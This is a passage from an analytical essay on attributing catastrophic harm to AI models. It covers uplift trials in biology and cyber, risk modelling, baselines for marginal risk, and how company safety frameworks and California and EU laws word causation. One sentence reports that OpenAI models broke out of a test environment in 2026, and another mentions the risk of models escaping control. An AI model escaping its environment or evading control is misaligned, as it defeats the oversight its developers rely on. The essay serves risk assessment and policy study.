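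The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least this large about 6 percent of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5 percent threshold. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. AI therefore seems to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped more of them finish.

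Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That makes sense if much of the skill involves recognising what healthy cells look like or handling equipment without contaminating it, since a video can show these things better than a chatbot can describe them.

### What the results imply for necessity

The formula that Tian and Pearl proved converts the cell-culture result into bounds on PN. The lower bound is (68.8 − 55.3)/68.8, or about 20 percent, and the upper bound is (100 − 55.3)/68.8, or about 65 percent. If the two success rates are exactly right, then between a fifth and two-thirds of the people who succeeded with AI would have failed without it. The upper bound is below 100 percent only because success was common in both groups.

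The success rates are only estimates, though, based on 53 successes among 77 people with AI access and 42 among 76 in the control group. Five more successes in the control group would have cut the lower bound on PN to about 10 percent. A rough 95 percent interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.97 to 1.60, so the lower bound could be anything from zero to 38 percent, and the data are compatible with AI having been necessary for none of the successes.

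Hong and colleagues also compared only the people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this group, 79.7 percent succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5 percent without it. This difference does pass the 5 percent significance threshold, and it gives PN bounds of 22 and 47 percent. But people chose whether to keep attending, and AI may have influenced that choice, so the random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

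For the three core tasks together, the bounds are zero and 100 percent. The four people who succeeded with AI might all have failed without it, or all have succeeded. The headline result of "no significant difference" is therefore no evidence that AI was needed or that it was not.

Because there were few successes, the researchers later fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. A risk ratio of 1.42 implies a PN of at least 30 percent, and a ratio of 2.62 implies at least 62 percent. The range includes 2, the threshold in the doubling-of-risk rule, but also values below 1, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the outcomes they registered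 in advance.

Many people took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only by practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI transcripts and found another obstacle in one task, an initial design step that required only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as completing this step correctly, of whom only 12 went on to succeed in the laboratory. According to the notebooks, just 29 had used a design that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), not 21 percent (12 of 56).

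The AI therefore caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect that a new trial could show more uplift. This is reasonable, but someone would have to run the trial to find out, because people who got the design right might still have failed at the lab work.

### Tasks on a computer

AI makes a much larger difference when no laboratory is involved. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. On a set of virology questions, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent.

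The odds ratio from this work is 4.16. It compares novices' odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) with and without AI. People usually misquote it as novices with AI being 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats those words. The ratio of accuracies, which the formula for PN needs, is nearer 3.5.

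| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Lowest possible PN | Highest possible PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 20% | 65% |
| Virology questions on a computer | 27.7% | 5.1% | 82% | 100% |
| All computer-based tasks | about 17% | about 5% | about 70% | 100% |

These bounds ignore sampling error, and the computer-based figures come from a weaker design. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered all the short questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with programming experience did the longer tasks, each either with AI or without it. The results are strong enough that AI almost certainly helped, but ten people are a small sample for estimating how much it would help novices in general.

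The exception was a task for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. The control group scored 58 percent on it and the AI group scored 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped with searching the literature, which the paper made unnecessary. This explanation is uncertain because some AI refusals and an accidental omission from the instructions also affected the task. If it is right, AI may have helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right document.

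AI models working alone often beat novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49 percent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. A trial therefore measures the user's skill at getting help from the AI as well as what the AI can do. A novice who simply trusted the model's answers would have scored higher on that test, and attackers may learn to trust them.

### People with scientific training

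Anthropic has run trials with trained biologists and reports the results in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In one trial, reported in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists with no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked 18 critical points, and a failure at any one of them would have ruined the procedure.

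The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But even the best protocol had two critical failures. If success means a protocol that would work, nobody in any group succeeded, so PN, the share of successes that depended on AI, is undefined.

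Anthropic's later exercises used a beneficial task, planning how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. All the teams used Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included plant disease specialists. The teams spent 16 hours on the work, which expert graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

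Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and published the results in September. This time the specialist teams did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

That last finding is the participants' opinion about what would have happened without AI, not direct evidence of necessity. The estimate of 40 to 95 days is also a judgement rather than a comparison with a control group. In the laboratory trial, people's opinions depended on whether they had used AI. Between the second week and the eighth, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. The seven participants may still be right, since the model they used was more than a year newer and the task needed no laboratory.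 Giving the same task to a few teams without AI would be a better test.

### From volunteers to attackers

Even a perfect trial measures only how often its volunteers succeed, and an attacker's situation differs in ways that could make AI's real effect larger or smaller than the measured one. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also forbade participants to ask anyone for help or to study outside the four-hour sessions. An attacker without AI could hire an expert or take a course, so the control group's success rate may be too low. The AI group's rate may also be too low, because an attacker with AI could practise for a year. One of the trial's designers, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect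 in the real world.

The trials are also too small to measure effects on rare successes. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming that AI would raise completion of the core tasks from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would probably have missed an effect close to the doubling of risk that a court might require. Catastrophic attacks succeed far less often than novices in a laboratory. If AI raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to detect the change reliably by the usual standards.

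AI may be decisive for a few people even if its average effect is small. If one person in a thousand could complete the work only with AI, a group of 77 would have only a 7 percent chance of including any such person, but a million users would include about a thousand. Evaluators can look for personal characteristics that make AI more useful, but this too requires enough successes to compare. Hong and colleagues could make this comparison only for cell culture, where they found no clear evidence that reasoning ability or earlier experience with biology or AI changed the effect of AI access.

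This problem is more serious before a model's release than after a catastrophe. An evaluator has to worry about everyone who might use the model, whereas an investigator can look for evidence about one attacker, such as repeated failures before that person had AI access.

Trials with novices provide little evidence about attackers who already have relevant training. In Anthropic's April tests, experts working with the model could construct largely feasible plans for catastrophic attacks, while the biologists without weapons or defence expertise could not. Anthropic also notes that experts have credible routes to such harm anyway. AI may therefore mostly save experts time, and whether it was necessary depends on whether that time mattered. AI may be necessary for a novice without being sufficient. According to the METR article, trials with experts are essential but will be much harder to run,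 because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

Finally, models change faster than researchers can test them. Setting up the laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and the whole project cost $1.9 million. Developers released four new frontier models while it was under way. METR's author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the models released in between. An old trial is a poor guide to what a new model can do, but it can still be useful for attribution. If an attacker used a model from mid-2025, the relevant trial is one that tested that model, even if newer models are much better.

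### AI acting alone

Some tests involve no human participants. In its April tests, Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the virology protocol by itself five times, with extra software tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those written by people using the model, but each had at least three. Tests like this help show whether a model is sufficient on its own, and in this one the model did not produce a protocol that would work.

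A cybersecurity test can cover every step of an attack, because the whole attack can take place on computers. Suppose a model takes over a simulated company network in every run without human help. In those conditions, starting the model is enough to cause the break-in. But if nobody is defending the simulated network, the model might still fail against a real company with an alert security team.

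A test of this kind has no control group, so it cannot show by itself that the AI was necessary. But if people always succeed with AI, the upper and lower bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) are equal, and PN is the probability that the attacker would have failed without AI. That probability would be close to 100 percent for someone with no hacking skills and no one to hire, and 10 percent for an intelligence agency whose own staff break into nine out of ten such networks.

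### From uplift to expected harm

A trial measures how AI affects the chance of success at a task, but AI can also change how many people attempt an attack, how often they try and how much damage they do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine these effects in one calculation. For deliberate misuse, the expected harm in a year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

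Suppose that without AI, 50 criminal groups each attack a power company twice a year. Four percent of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage, so the expected harm is $40 million a year. Now suppose that AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attacks per group to three a year, the success rate to 6 percent and the damage per success to $12 million. None of the four figures rises by more than half, but the expected harm more than triples, to $129.6 million a year.

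If a trial measured only success rates, researchers would calculate a risk ratio of 1.5 and attribute a third of the successful attacks to AI. In the full calculation, about 69 percent of the expected harm is additional to what would have occurred without AI. Much of the difference comes from attacks that nobody would have attempted without AI, which a trial cannot detect because its organisers decide how many people take part. Dividing the increase among the four factors would require a method such as the Shapley value, because each factor's effect depends on the others.

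The method has six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, break each into these factors, estimate the factors without AI, choose measurements of AI ability, ask experts how that ability changes each factor, and combine the answers.

The probability that an attack succeeds can be broken down by stage. If every stage is necessary, the overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage, given success at the one before. Modest improvements at each stage can therefore produce a large overall improvement. With five stages at 50 percent each, about 3 percent of attacks succeed. At 60 percent each, about 8 percent do. But if AI leaves one very difficult stage unchanged, the overall probability stays low however much the other stages improve. This may partly explain why novices with AI got further in the laboratory than those without it but did not finish more often.

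Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They used scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) instead of uplift trials, because trials are expensive and their results apply only to the models tested. A benchmark score does not measure how many more attacks will succeed, so the researchers relied on experts' estimates. They asked each expert to imagine an AI that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty and nothing harder, and then to estimate each factor for attackers with access to it.

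Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for every factor, discussed their answers and then revised them. A computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges and multiplied them, producing a spread of possible harms. The experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the thousands of estimates needed across all the scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked its estimates.

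AI at the level of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and all four factors contributed. But the result depends heavily on the experts' judgement. They disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert's estimate with AI help was three times lower than the baseline without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities than the human experts did, by up to 70 percent. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help people find where they disagree.

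*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, provides some evidence of how well experts make this kind of estimate. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, 77 people were asked to predict them. The median prediction was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 percent, even though they knew the work best. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, were closer at 8 and 16 percent, but they also predicted an effect that the trial did not find.

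The same people estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent when they imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. A hypothetical fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk.

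The increase in the forecast from 0.3 to 0.7 percent does not isolate AI's causal effect. A forecaster who hears of a surprising trial result may also revise their view of how easily novices learn laboratory work, or of what AI can do for experts, and the increase combines all these revisions. Treating the whole increase as AI's effect would suggest that AI was more likely than not necessary for such an outbreak. To isolate that effect, Parry and colleagues would have had to ask how likely the outbreak would be if the same capable models existed and nobody could use them.

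## Substitute tools and the choice of baseline

In the invented example of the criminal groups, 12 in 100 succeed with model A and 4 in 100 succeed with no AI, so the probability of necessity (PN) is at least 67 percent for a successful attack that used A. Suppose that 10 in 100 succeed with a rival, model B. If we compare A with B instead of with no AI, the lower bound on PN falls to (12 − 10)/12, or 17 percent, and the risk ratio falls from 3 to 1.2. A claimant who relies on the doubling-of-risk rule would therefore win if the baseline is no AI but lose if it is B.

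The baseline is the world with which we compare the actual one, and marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. B's developer can choose a baseline too, and compared with A, B adds no risk, because groups with B succeed less often. Together the two models raised the success rate from 4 to as many as 12 in 100. But if each developer used the other's model as the baseline, A's developer would report an increase of 2 in 100 and B's developer would report none, so neither would report the remaining 6.

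### Five baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the London research centre GovAI, describes several baselines that AI companies could use. The success rates in this table are again invented.

| What the groups have instead of A | Successes per 100 groups | Risk ratio for A | Lowest possible PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 3.0 | 67% |
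| Only the AI models of 2023 | 5 | 2.4 | 58% |
| A human expert | 7 | 1.7 | 42% |
| The same developer's previous model | 9 | 1.3 | 25% |
| A competitor's model, B | 10 | 1.2 | 17% |

A no-AI baseline shows what the technology as a whole has changed. Murray and colleagues use one in their method for modelling risk, and rely heavily on how often similar events happened in the past. Estimating the baseline this way will get harder as AI spreads, because recent records come from a world in which attackers and defenders both use it. Murray and colleagues also note that loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline. Without AI there is no system to lose control of, so the whole risk counts as added.

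Fixing the baseline to the tools available on a given date keeps the comparison stable as new models appear, but that baseline resembles the present less each year. Comparing a model with the developer's previous one shows what the upgrade adds. A human expert is a reasonable baseline only for attackers who could find and pay one.

Before a release, a developer can choose among these worlds. An investigator who asks whether A was necessary for a particular attack has less choice, because removing A leaves B in place. The answer depends on what the attackers would have done without A, and they might not have chosen the best substitute. If 60 in 100 groups would have switched to B and the other 40 gone without AI, we would expect 7.6 successes in 100 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4), and PN would be at least 37 percent. If B was available but not used, A would still be a cause under the NESS test, even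 with a PN of zero.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. The term is loose in that example, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which type they used, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports that developers use various baselines.

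### What OpenAI and Anthropic compare their models with

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Some references are slight. Amazon, for example, considers whether a model provides uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. Microsoft counts open-weight models among the tools already available. Google DeepMind may relax its security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a catastrophe could happen without its model.

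OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline at one stage and a post-AI baseline at another. The pre-AI baseline applies when OpenAI decides which dangerous capabilities to track. A capability must meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm is "net new", meaning that the outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools (for example, those available as of 2021) and without frontier AI, the most advanced models. A harm can therefore be net new even if a competitor's frontier model already makes it possible. The description of the outcome also includes its scale, its cost and the kind of attacker, so an attack that only a government can carry out today may be net new if AI lets a small gang carry it out.

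OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons also uses a 2021 baseline. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available that year. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline year is 2024.

OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model that has crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds and lacks comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

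These conditions do not cover every use of the comparison. Whenever OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not specify how much weight to give this baseline, and it does not require public disclosure of this step. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework. It was still applying the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time.

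Anthropic has changed its policy more. According to Williams and colleagues, the May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another company passed the same capability threshold without equivalent measures, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be "small". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February 2026. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, it turned some earlier unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Other commitments still apply regardless of what competitors do, including Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

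Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

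If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it commits to comparing its models and safeguards with competitors', explaining how the comparison affected its assessment, describing the benefits of going ahead, and reporting what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is limited.

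The comparison can also make Anthropic's policy stricter. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead.

### "Others already offer it"

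A developer who relies on a competitor baseline is making an argument with three steps:

1. Rivals already offer the dangerous capability, with weaker safeguards than mine.
2. Anyone I turned away would get the same help from a rival, so withholding my model would prevent nothing.
3. My model therefore adds no risk.

Developers cannot easily check what their rivals offer, and they are sometimes unsure even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A rival's published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods, and the rival may keep some safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could bias these judgements. If so, the mistakes would tend to favour weaker safeguards.

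Checking is easier for open-weight models, because anyone can download one, test it and try to remove its safeguards. Williams and colleagues think that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies use open models as a baseline for security measures, though the code is less clear about other safeguards. The distinction makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model's weights if equally capable weights are free to download.

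Suppose that model B is as capable as A and has no safeguards. Attackers whom A refuses will turn to B only if they know it can help them and they can use it without much trouble. Some will know only the more famous model, and others may be unable to run an open-weight model on their own machines. Williams and colleagues expect switching to be easy in most cases but not all. Even attackers who switch may lose time, which could give the grid operator a chance to repair the flaw.

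The two models may also do more damage together than either can alone. Suppose A is better at getting into the network and B at controlling the substations, so groups with both succeed 20 times in 100. If groups with only B succeed 10 times in 100, removing A would prevent half of the successes, and PN is at least 50 percent. A trial that gave each group only one model would not detect this.

For accidents, it mostly doesn't matter whether a substitute is available. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 each year. A company with 10 million users then endangers 100 people a year. If a competitor with 50 million users adopts the same weak safeguards, it endangers another 500, regardless of what the first company did. Similarly, Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, a second such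 model could double the risk.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. It was worried about what its own models might do during development. The availability of a competitor's product would not change that risk, so a competitor baseline would be irrelevant.

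The argument also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take account of the risk they expect from competitors' systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose A's developer drops a safeguard because B has none, while B's developer has none because it expects A's to go. Each may be right that it could prevent very little alone, even if together they could prevent many attacks. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer limits this effect, because two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other. But the least careful company would still determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. Anthropic's word "unavoidably" also depends on whether rivals' behaviour is fixed, since a rival's risk is avoidable if the rival would respond to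 an example, an agreement or a law.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that AI carries no fixed probability of disaster and that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models. If withholding a model prevented nothing, Anthropic's pause would have drawbacks and no benefit. It is too early to know whether attackers will use other models instead, or whether other developers will slow down too.

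A may have contributed to the harm even if withholding it would have prevented nothing. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after working at five mines. Exposure at any two of them would have been enough to cause it. Each company can truthfully say that protecting the worker would not have prevented the cancer, because the other four mines would still have caused it. Some courts would nevertheless hold all the companies liable. The mines resemble variant (d) of the grid attack, in which any two of three programs were enough. Williams and colleagues add that a developer that adopts a safeguard and later relaxes it to match a competitor may be in a particularly weak legal position, because it can hardly call the risk unforeseeable.

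### Ten small steps

A post-AI baseline rises with every release. Suppose that each new model makes a catastrophic attack 5 percent more likely than the one before, and that developers consider this increase acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is 63 percent higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and after 15 it has more than doubled. If five developers each make ten releases, and each compares its new model with the riskiest one available, the 50 increases multiply the risk by more than 11.

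This can happen without any misreporting. Compared with its predecessor, each model accounts for 0.05/1.05, or about 5 percent, of the risk after its release. Compared with the world before the first release, the ten models together account for 0.63/1.63, or 39 percent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It particularly opposes judging each open-weight release against the developer's previous one. The danger is greater with open-weight releases because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

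A developer could also exploit the rising baseline by dividing a large improvement into small releases. One release that raised the risk by 63 percent would exceed a limit of 10 percent, but ten successive releases that each raised it by 5 percent would add up to the same increase and all comply. A fixed baseline prevents this, because the developer would have to report the whole increase at the tenth release.

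The calculation assumes that the increases compound and that nothing offsets them. Better defences could reduce the risk between releases, and some new models may not make attacks any easier. Percentages can also mislead, because their importance depends on the size of the original risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage increase in deaths from shark attacks, and recommends expressing marginal risk in absolute terms. The increases would then no longer compound, but they would still add up. If each release could add five expected deaths a year, ten releases could add 50.

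Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI and disclose more about what affects the risk. They also want developers to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. That would require someone to estimate the total risk, and developers who use marginal risk are often trying to avoid making that estimate.

### Is marginal risk worth measuring?

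The AI researcher David Krueger rejects marginal risk as a justification for building dangerous systems. He imagines a virus laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic every month. Learning that another laboratory was equally careless would not make its managers' conduct more acceptable. Krueger also notes that there are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts. If one developer's marginal risk is between a third and a tenth of the total, he argues, it is still too large to tolerate when the danger is a serious chance of human extinction.

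The laboratory example fits accidents and loss of control better than misuse. A second careless laboratory adds another chance of a leak, but criminals who can already use B may not succeed more often if A is also available.

Dividing the risk by the number of developers is also accurate only when the risk is small, as Krueger acknowledges. Suppose that three developers each have an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe that destroys the world. The total risk is 1 − (1 − q)³, and removing the third developer would reduce it by q(1 − q)². If q is 1 percent, the total is about 3 percent and the third developer adds about 1 percentage point. If q is 95 percent, the total is 99.99 percent and the third developer adds only 0.24 points, because one of the other two would almost certainly have caused the catastrophe anyway.

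A regulator who looked only at marginal risk would therefore prefer the developer with a 95 percent chance of destroying the world to the one with a 1 percent chance. Marginal risk fails here, as the but-for test does, because the catastrophe is overdetermined. This is a better argument against marginal risk than Krueger's division, because it shows that marginal risk can be lowest when the danger is greatest.

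Marginal risk has a practical advantage over absolute risk, which is hard to measure because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and have left little evidence. Williams and colleagues accept this and consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, though they object to using competitors as the baseline. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a comparative method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system but cannot establish how often either gets the right answer. European transport regulation has a similar principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art.

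When a new system replaces an old one, total risk changes by the difference between their risks. But a new AI model usually joins its competitors on the market, so total risk may rise even if the new model is no more dangerous than the others. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

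The better argument for a competitor baseline is that safeguards take time and computing power, and filters sometimes block legitimate research. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models in training and testing needs roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If a filter prevents no attacks because attackers can easily get an equally capable model for free, the developer could do more good by spending the money on something else, such as helping power companies find flaws in their software. This argument justifies dropping a filter only if the developer has good evidence about what attackers would do without its model, and it does not justify dropping safeguards against accidents. Someone other than the developer should also check whether the filter is useless, because the developer would save money by concluding that it is.

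### Information that is already public

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have regulated the largest AI models. It excluded harms from information a model provided if an ordinary person could reasonably have got the same information from public sources other than models covered by the bill or their derivatives. This baseline might still have included smaller models, because the bill covered only very large and expensive ones.

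SB 53, which became law in 2025, closes that gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a frontier model provides if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The law defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general purpose and range of uses, with no minimum size. A developer can therefore use a textbook, a scientific paper or published code to claim the exclusion, but not a rival model.

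In the grid case, if hackers had already published a program very similar to the one A wrote, the exclusion would cover the risk from A's version. If only B could have written such a program, the exclusion would not apply, even if B would have served the group equally well. Nor would it apply because the group could have hired an expert, since private advice is not publicly accessible. The baseline therefore does not rise when competitors release better models, although it can rise when people publish more dangerous information.

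The test's outcome depends heavily on what counts as a "substantially similar form". The facts needed for an attack may be scattered across fifty papers, while a model can combine them into instructions and correct the user's mistakes. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices did far better on virology questions with AI than with the internet alone, so access to public sources was clearly not equivalent to access to a model. Evidence that each fact was public would probably not be enough for a developer to show that the complete instructions were also public.

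The wording is also unclear about AI-generated text and code that people publish. If someone posts B's sabotage program on a website, the source could be either the website or B. If courts treated the website as the source, A's developer could rely on a rival model's output after all, as long as someone had put it online.

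## Necessity and contribution in laws and company safety frameworks

Anyone who writes a rule about catastrophic AI harm has to choose a baseline and the words that connect a model to the harm. California's SB 53 covers models that would "materially contribute" to mass deaths, the European Union's AI Act covers incidents that a system "directly or indirectly leads to", and Meta once reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack. In the grid case, which of these phrases a rule uses can determine whether it applies to model A.

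### Meta's change of threshold

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025), published on 3 February, starts from catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent. For each outcome, it describes threat scenarios that might be enough to produce it. Meta then rates a model by what it would add to those scenarios. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps this structure but changes the causal wording.

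| Level | February 2025 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development "could substantially contribute to" a threat scenario, or deployment "could uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| High | The model provides "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario but does not enable one | Deployment "could substantially contribute to" a threat scenario |
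| Moderate (Version 2: "Moderate or lower") | No significant uplift | No substantial contribution |

"Uniquely enable" is a necessity test applied in advance. Model A would meet it only in variant (a) of the grid attack, where nothing else could have supplied the program. In the other three variants, at least one other model could have done so.

Meta's 2025 argument for the test was invalid. The company reasoned that if a model did not uniquely enable an essential part of the route to a catastrophe, nobody could use the model to cause that catastrophe, "because this essential part is still a barrier". But in variant (b), A fails the test because B could also get the attackers past the barrier, so the barrier is already gone.

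The 2025 levels also had no obvious place for such a model. A was not Critical, because it was not unique, and it was not High, because that level excluded models that enabled a scenario. An assessor might have called it Moderate because it added little to what B already offered, and Meta would then have been free to release it. Or the assessor might have excluded the scenario altogether, because the framework covered only "net new" outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, and B was an existing tool.

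Version 2 closes most of this gap. An outcome now counts as net new if people cannot achieve it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so it stays within the framework even if a rival model could also enable it. A would reach High in variant (b) as well as (a). The necessity test remains only as one of two ways for a model to reach Critical.

The scenarios changed too, which matters as much for the grid attack as the new threshold does. The first cyber scenario in 2025 required "complete end to end automation" of an attack on a network with state-of-the-art security. Model A only wrote a program, which the group ran, so A would have fallen outside that scenario even in variant (a). Version 2 instead requires that an AI system "substantially contributes to the compromise" of a network with typical security, with large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.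 The attack must also take significantly less money or time than it would without frontier AI. This test is still counterfactual, but it compares how much money or time the attack takes rather than asking whether it is possible, and rival models do not affect the baseline.

One advantage of the new wording is that a developer can apply it largely by testing its own model. Under the 2025 wording, Meta also had to know what every other model could do. If B's developer had withdrawn B, A would have become Critical without having changed.

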